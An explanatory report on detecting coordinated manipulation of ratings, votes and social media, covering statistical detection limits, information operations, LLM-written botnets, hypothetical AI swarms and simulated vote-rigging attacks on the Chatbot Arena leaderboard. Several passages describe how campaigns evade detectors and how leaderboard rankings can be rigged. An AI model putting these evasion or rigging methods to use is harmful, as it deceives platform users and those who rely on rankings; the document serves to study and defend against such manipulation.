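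But mobilisation can also bring out information that a score would otherwise miss. Customers may organise because they have discovered a hidden charge or a safety problem that others haven't noticed. If the platform discounts their reviews, the score will describe past customers' satisfaction accurately but mislead future customers about the risk. Similarly, some complaints in the Steam protests that Valve classed as off-topic could matter to future buyers.

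The rule can also favour businesses over their customers. A restaurant that asks every satisfied diner by email for a review is mobilising people too, but those reviews arrive steadily and don't look like a burst. A detector that flags only the customers' protest would correct one biased sample and leave the other in place.

How a mobilised group is treated should therefore depend on what the score is for. A product rating can reasonably give the group less weight while leaving its reviews visible, provided someone checks whether the complaint reveals a real fault. In a petition or an election, persuading people to take part is a legitimate way to win, so open mobilisation alone is no reason to discount anyone's vote. Quadratic funding is harder because its formula rewards broad support but overpays donors who care about one another's benefit.

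### Appeals and reversals

Appeals can correct some mistakes, but the number of successful appeals is a poor measure of how many mistakes a detector made. In the opening example, the detector flagged 4,950 honest accounts and 800 manipulators. Suppose 10% of the honest users appeal and 80% of their appeals succeed, while 30% of the manipulators appeal and 10% of theirs succeed. The platform then removes 420 flags, 396 from honest accounts and 24 from manipulators. Successful appeals make up 57% of all appeals but reverse only 7% of all flags, although 86% of the flags were wrong. The other 4,554 honest accounts remain flagged.

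There may be few appeals from honest people because many don't know they have been penalized. People will notice if their account disappears, but probably not if their vote is reduced to a third of its usual weight.

Reversals that a platform makes on its own are also hard to interpret. Amos and colleagues found that by 2020, Yelp had restored 41.3% of the reviews that were hidden in 2012. That figure isn't a false positive rate, because Yelp may have changed its software or learned more about the reviewers, and it could have restored some fakes. Even where the original decision was wrong, restoring the review years later does little for a restaurant that needed it in 2012.

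Prominent or well-organised groups may get mistakes corrected more easily. Clarivate reinstated *Zootaxa* within weeks of taxonomists' protests, and according to Graphika, K-pop fans mobilised to reverse Twitter's removal of the singer Kim Jong-hyun's account. A small club is much less likely to attract attention when a platform quietly discounts its votes.

A platform can get a better estimate by having staff investigate a random sample of flagged accounts, whether or not anyone has complained. In the opening example, a sample of 200 would contain about 172 honest accounts, enough to show that most of the detector's flags were wrong. If staff also recorded which communities the honest accounts belonged to, they could see whether the mistakes were concentrated in a few communities.

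## How disguised campaigns escape detection

Staff who investigate a sample of flagged accounts can estimate how many are honest, but they learn nothing about campaigns the detector never flagged. An organiser can avoid a burst by spreading votes over time, and reviewers can avoid mutual bids by working in rings. Better detectors will catch some of these campaigns but not all, because no method can reliably distinguish a small group's behaviour from chance if it differs only slightly from other people's.

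### How large and how similar a group has to be

Iannucci and colleagues calculate where this limit lies. They use a table with a row and a column for each of *n* accounts, in which every cell scores how surprising a pair's timing is under a null model. If the pair's *p*-value is *p*, the score is

−ln *p* − 1

A *p* of 0.5 gives a score of −0.31, and a *p* of 0.05 gives 2.0. Scores for independent pairs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. A campaign of *k* accounts adds a block of *k* × *k* cells whose scores average μ, the signal strength. The analyst doesn't know whether there is a block or which accounts are in it.

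Detection is impossible if μ is below the smaller of

√(2 ln(*n*/*k*)/(*k* − 1)) and √2 × *n*/*k*²

"Impossible" here means that no test is reliable, however much computing power it uses. For every test, the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss add up to at least 0.34, compared with 1 for a coin toss.

Detection is easy if μ is above the smaller of

√*n*/(*k* − 1) and √(2*n*(*n* − 1))/(*k*(*k* − 1))

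Each of these two values is for a fast test. The right-hand value is for a test that adds up every score in the table, which works well for large groups. The left-hand value is for a spectral test, which looks for a single dominant pattern by calculating the table's largest eigenvalue and works better for small groups. Detection is hard in the range between impossible and easy.

The table gives the boundaries for three cases, including the item with 200 honest ratings and 40 planted fives. In this model, a pair of campaign accounts has a *p* below 0.05 with probability 0.05<sup>1/(1 + μ)</sup>, compared with 5% for an independent pair.

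| Accounts | Campaign size | Impossible below | Easy above | Campaign pairs with *p* below 0.05 at the easy boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | 0.47 | 2.04 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 5.9% |
| 240 | 40 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 8.5% |

A campaign of 500 contains 124,750 pairs. At a signal of 0.057, these pairs add about 7,100 to the sum of all scores, as much as the sum typically varies by chance. A campaign of 50 has only 1,225 pairs, so even at a signal of 2.04 it adds only 2,500, and the analyst has to use the spectral test instead.

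In the hard range, an analyst could in principle search every group, but 10,000 accounts contain about 10<sup>135</sup> groups of 50. For groups smaller than √*n*, "hard" means only that these two fast tests fail, so someone may find a better one. The exhaustive search is guaranteed to work for a group of 50 only from 0.66 upward, and no one has proved that it works all the way down to 0.47.

Campaigns are also harder to detect in a larger population. With a million accounts instead of 10,000, the easy boundary for a campaign of 50 rises from 2.04 to 20.4. Searching only among the 240 people who rated one item is much easier, but it still requires a voting history for each of them, and an account that has voted only once has no other votes to compare.

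Detecting that a campaign exists is also easier than identifying its members. The test that sums all the scores can show that a table contains too much synchrony without identifying any account involved.

### Combining several kinds of behaviour

An analyst can strengthen a weak signal by combining several kinds of action, such as reposts, hashtags and links. If a campaign has the same signal μ in *M* independent kinds of action, adding each pair's scores across them multiplies the signal by *M* but the noise by only √*M*. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore rises by a factor of √*M*, which has the same effect as dividing every threshold by √*M*.

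Suppose a campaign of 50 among 10,000 accounts has a signal of 0.3 in each of four kinds of action. Each signal is below the 0.47 boundary, so no test could reliably detect the campaign from any one of them. The four together have a signal of 0.6, which is above the impossible range. The combined signal would reach the easy range only with more than 40 such kinds of action.

Iannucci and colleagues found a smaller gain in data on 26 known information operations. They examined seven kinds of action, which could have lowered the thresholds by a factor of √7, or 2.6. But two accounts that share hashtags may never repost the same message, and in the typical operation the average pair could be compared on only 1.34 of the seven kinds. The same calculation then gives a factor of about 1.2.

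Campaigns also divide their work, so the accounts that push a hashtag may not be the ones that reply to journalists. Combining scores for different kinds of action then weakens the strongest signal by mixing it with weaker ones. Every operation that was easy to detect in the combined data was already easy to detect from at least one kind of action alone.

### The test on 26 information operations

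Iannucci and colleagues built 199 networks, one for each operation and kind of action, linking accounts that had acted on the same items. For each pair of linked accounts, they measured how soon one acted after the other and compared the average gap with 100 random versions. They repeated this under four null models, which differ in what they keep from the real timing. They then used a spectral method to pick out the accounts most likely to belong to the campaign.

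| What the null model keeps | Networks in the easy range | Median F1, easy | Median F1, hard | Median F1, impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the period in which that kind of action occurred | 84% | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Each account's active period | 81% | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Each account's habits by day and hour | 54% | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Each item's rise and fall in popularity | 36% | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

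The boundaries between the easy, hard and impossible ranges predicted well how much of a campaign the method would recover. In the hard and impossible ranges, it typically found almost none. Even the easy-range results are optimistic, because the researchers supplied the number of campaign accounts in each network. Median recall in that range was also only 34% to 38% when measured against all of an operation's accounts, including those missing from the network.

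A platform can't look up its own position in this table, because Iannucci and colleagues used the labels to measure each campaign's signal, but it can use the formulas to work out what it would miss. Finding nothing suspicious among 10,000 accounts is fairly good evidence against a closely synchronised group of 500, but weak evidence against a loosely synchronised group of 50.

Finding a dense group is not good evidence that it is the campaign. Under each null model, a significance test detected a pattern stronger than chance in at least 186 of the 199 networks. But the accounts the spectral method picked out matched the campaign better than a random selection in only 91 to 146 of them, depending on the null model.

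The gap was widest when the researchers pooled all seven kinds of action. The pooled data put most operations in the easy range, but the median precision was only 0.04 to 0.22, so at least three quarters of the accounts picked out in a typical operation were ordinary control accounts. The groups picked out had signals 1.5 to 3.8 times as strong as the campaigns'. The theory assumes that a campaign is the only synchronised group in the data, but real data also contain honest synchronised groups.

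### Excusing honest synchrony can hide a campaign

Big news can set off honest and coordinated bursts at the same time, so a null model that allows for the honest burst may also hide the coordinated one. Suppose 300 fans and 50 hired accounts all repost an announcement within ten minutes. Both groups will look suspicious under a null model that assumes reposts happen at random times of the day, but neither will if the model allows for a rush in the first ten minutes.

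This choice greatly weakened detection in the 26 operations. Under the null model that preserved each item's popularity over time, half of the networks showed no signal. In a typical network, only about 5% of campaign pairs had a *p* below 0.05, which is what chance would produce.

This failure comes partly from the data, which included only a sample of ordinary accounts. As a result, many of the posts and links had exactly two sharers in the data. If each account shared the item once, the null model could redraw their times only from those two moments, so the random gap could never be longer than the real one and *p* was always 1. A platform with complete records would have this problem less often.

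The simpler null models separated campaigns from ordinary accounts more clearly, but they also made ordinary pairs look more synchronised than independent accounts should. None of the four models accounted for both people's daily habits and an item's popularity. A model that did would be fairer to honest groups, but Iannucci and colleagues warn that it could also treat genuine coordination as normal behaviour. Choosing a null model therefore involves a trade-off between flagging honest groups and missing real campaigns, which more data of the same kind won't remove.

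### Labelled campaigns are the ones somebody caught

The simplest null models recovered campaigns best, which is suspicious. They work only if campaign accounts are active at noticeably different hours from ordinary accounts. This suggests that the known campaigns were not hiding in ordinary patterns of activity. Campaigns that hid better may be missing from the data because the platform never found them.

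Testing a detector only on campaigns that a platform has already caught can greatly inflate its measured recall. Suppose there are 100 campaigns, 60 crude and 40 well disguised. The platform catches 90% of the crude ones and 10% of the disguised ones, so researchers receive 54 crude campaigns and four disguised ones. If they build a detector with the same catch rates, it will find about 49 of those 58, a recall of 84%. Its recall across all 100 campaigns is only 58%. Collecting more labels from the same platform would not correct the error.

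In *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026) identified 734,173 crude accounts on X, which posted mainly in Chinese and mostly repeated wording that several accounts had used. X had suspended 96.8% of them, compared with 22% of a sample of other Chinese-language accounts in the same data. X doesn't publish its reasons for individual suspensions, so these figures don't measure how accurate X or the researchers were. But given the high suspension rate, data based on suspensions probably contain a great many crude accounts. The figures don't show how many accounts vary their wording and remain active.

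The way researchers choose ordinary accounts for comparison can also make a detector look more accurate than it is. In the data on the 26 operations, researchers selected control accounts by the hashtags and dates of each campaign and collected at most 100 posts from each account on those dates. The campaign accounts' records covered longer periods. Two actions ten minutes apart are much more surprising in a record that spans two years than in one that spans a week, so the same behaviour could look suspicious in a campaign account and normal in a control account.

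Simulated attacks avoid the selection problem but depend on guesses about real attackers, so neither approach reliably estimates how many current campaigns a detector misses.

### Accounts run by language models

Language models make it easy to give every account its own wording, which weakens detectors that look for repeated text. Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, tested several other signs on a Twitter botnet called fox8, comparing its 1,140 accounts with 1,140 human ones. The botnet used ChatGPT to write posts that promoted cryptocurrency scams, among other things.

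Their own method tracks how an account's behaviour changes over time. It writes each account's history as a string of letters, such as T for a post, r for a repost and p for a reply, and cuts the string into sessions wherever the account paused for more than an hour. It then measures how much each session differs from the one before, summarises these differences in twenty numbers, and classifies the account by comparing its numbers with those of the most similar labelled accounts.

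They also ran three existing methods, which look for shared reposts, shared hashtags and similar posting times, and repeated the comparison on 32 information operations.

| Method | F1 on fox8 | Average F1 on 32 operations | Lowest F1 on any operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in behaviour | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Shared reposts | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Shared hashtags | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Posting times | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

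Varied text did not hide the fox8 botnet. Its accounts still reposted the same material and posted at different times from the human accounts, so the methods based on reposts and posting times found nearly all of them. The hashtag method found only 21%. A language model therefore disguises the behaviour it controls, which in this botnet seems to have been little beyond the wording.

The same methods did much worse on the 32 operations. The repost method found nobody in nine of them. Half of the accounts in each dataset belonged to the campaign, so flagging every account would have given an F1 of 0.67, higher than the averages for shared reposts and shared hashtags.

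The method based on changing behaviour was more consistent, but to classify each account it used the labels of the campaign's other accounts, which a platform facing a new campaign would not have. Many of the control accounts had also posted only sporadically, which may have made them easier to tell apart from the campaign's accounts. The comparison is good evidence that no single sign works on every campaign, but weaker evidence that behaviour change would reveal an unknown one.

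Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe a more capable kind of campaign, in which a swarm of AI-controlled accounts would keep lasting identities, pursue a common goal in different styles, adapt to people's reactions and need little human supervision. Their posting rhythms could vary as much as their wording, which would weaken detectors that rely on synchronized activity. An operator could also train a swarm to reproduce the patterns of a genuine grassroots movement.

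This is mostly a forecast, since Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms conditionally and do not measure how often a detector misses a swarm. The reasoning is sound, because a detector that looks for improbable similarity has less to find when accounts are less alike. But it applies less to votes than to posts. A campaign can express an opinion in many ways, but to raise a product's rating, its accounts all have to rate that product. If the same accounts work on many products, their votes form a dense group, and FRAUDAR's guarantee that camouflage can't lower such a group's score holds whether people or software control the accounts.

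### Vote rigging in Chatbot Arena

Researchers have studied the limits of vote-based detection closely in Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a public ranking of language models. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives models A and B scores *a* and *b* such that A should win with probability

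1/(1 + e<sup>−(*a* − *b*)</sup>)

Hiding the models' names should stop people from voting for a favourite, but it is a weak safeguard. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that a simple classifier could recognise a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy. In an offline simulation, raising the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 votes, spread over about 206,000 interactions because the attacker had to wait for the model to appear. With a limit of 100 interactions per account, the attacker would need about 2,060 accounts. *InterPol* (2026) finds that identifying anonymous models better reduces the number of interactions needed.

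An attacker can also vote in comparisons that don't include the favoured model. All the scores depend on one another, so a vote against a close rival can lift the favoured model past it. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated this with about 1.7 million historical votes. When they added 20,000 votes, the favoured model rose by about four places on average if they manipulated only the comparisons that included it, and by about ten if they manipulated every comparison.

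They tried three defences:

- Suspending users who kept casting the same vote removed 80% of the gain from one simple attack, but attackers who varied their votes could avoid it.
- Testing whether a user's votes differed from the usual pattern worked against some attacks. When the attacker mixed in ordinary votes, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect.
- Discarding improbable votes reduced the gain from about ten places to six or seven, even at the strictest setting.

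The strictest setting would also remove many honest votes, because it discards every win by a model that had less than a 30% chance of winning. If honest users prefer A to B 75% of the time, the filter removes the other 25% of their votes, and A appears to win every comparison. The ranking would then exaggerate the differences it had already estimated.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* proposes a test for attackers who try to look ordinary by following the public ranking whenever the favoured model is absent. If the platform publishes a slightly altered ranking, the attacker's votes will follow the alterations, but honest votes won't. Larger alterations catch attackers more often but make the public ranking less accurate. The platform has also used or planned logins, rate limits and tests for bots, which make each vote more expensive.

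Some attacks need no false votes. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, simulated people choosing prompts that suit a particular model, such as questions in a language it handles unusually well. They added copies of real votes from such comparisons, up to about 10% of the total, and some models rose by as many as 15 places. A detector that looks for dishonest voters would miss this attack, because each voter may sincerely prefer the better answer. The bias comes from which questions people ask, much as a public call for reviews biases who responds.

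Companies can also raise a model's rank by entering copies of a second model that usually loses to it but often beats its rivals. The copies give the first model extra wins and its rivals extra losses. Adding ten copies raised one model from 19th place to fourth. Fleisig and colleagues tested a defence that gives more weight to wins by models that perform well overall. It cut the largest gain from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose from 2.74 places to 2.81. Weighting each language or subject equally could reduce the effect of selected prompts, though the platform would have to decide which categories to use.

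All of these attacks were simulated. Fleisig and colleagues used about 100,000 votes and found that the number of manipulated votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes in the ranking. Moving a model two or three places took fewer than 2,000 manipulated votes in their data. The main text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so the same move there would take up to about 100,000. In January 2025 the platform said it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. That is reassuring about crude attacks, but the platform would not have known about an attack that went undetected.

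### When a missed campaign matters

A missed campaign does little harm if it hardly moves the score. If a detector catches 36 of the 40 planted fives in the running example, the remaining four raise the mean from 3.00 to 3.04, about half the chance error. Similarly, Schroeder and colleagues cite research on Russia's 2016 Twitter operation that found 1% of users saw 70% of its content and detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Ichikawa and colleagues found that most reactions in the large cascades they could observe came from the coordinated accounts.

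Dou, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning*, therefore judge a detector by the practical effect of the fake reviews it misses. They estimate the effect on a business's revenue as

β<sub>0</sub> × (change in the average of all reviews) + β<sub>1</sub> × (change in the average of elite reviews)

Elite reviewers are people the site recognises for frequent, high-quality reviews, and customers see their reviews more often. The two β values, taken from earlier research on Yelp, convert changes in rating into changes in revenue.

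Suppose ten of the 200 honest raters are elite and their ratings average 3.0. The elite average stays at 3.0 if the four missed accounts are ordinary, but rises to 3.57 if all four are elite. The detector's recall is 90% and the overall mean is 3.04 in both cases, but the practical effect is much larger in the second.

Dou and colleagues found only a weak correlation between detectors' recall and the practical effect of simulated attacks. Many detectors with high recall still let the attacks have a large effect. One reason is that staff can check only the most suspicious reviews. Obvious fakes from new accounts can fill their queue and produce a high detection rate while a few fakes from elite accounts stay up.

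They also found that each fixed detector was vulnerable to at least one attack strategy, so they combined several detectors and adjusted the weights in a simulated contest, in which the attacker kept switching to whichever strategy worked best. The resulting combination better limited the practical effect of the worst attacks the attacker could create, but only for mixtures of the strategies included in the contest. The calculation also treats false alarms as harmless because staff check every flagged review. A platform that deletes votes automatically would have to count the harm from false alarms as well.

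A small change in a score can have a large effect on a ranking. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, examined 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena and found that adding nine votes (0.02%) could change which model came first. This was true even if every added vote went to the higher-scoring of the two models compared, because the choice of which models to compare also affects the ranking. In three of the six other datasets, adding up to 5% more votes did not change the leader.

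The top models in the fragile rankings were nearly tied, so the nine votes changed their order but barely changed their estimated quality. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that putting one model clearly ahead of another, with no overlap between their confidence intervals, took about 13 times as many changes on average. Displaying such models as tied would leave an attacker much less to gain from a handful of votes, but a site that gives the leader a prize or a front-page position still has to choose one.
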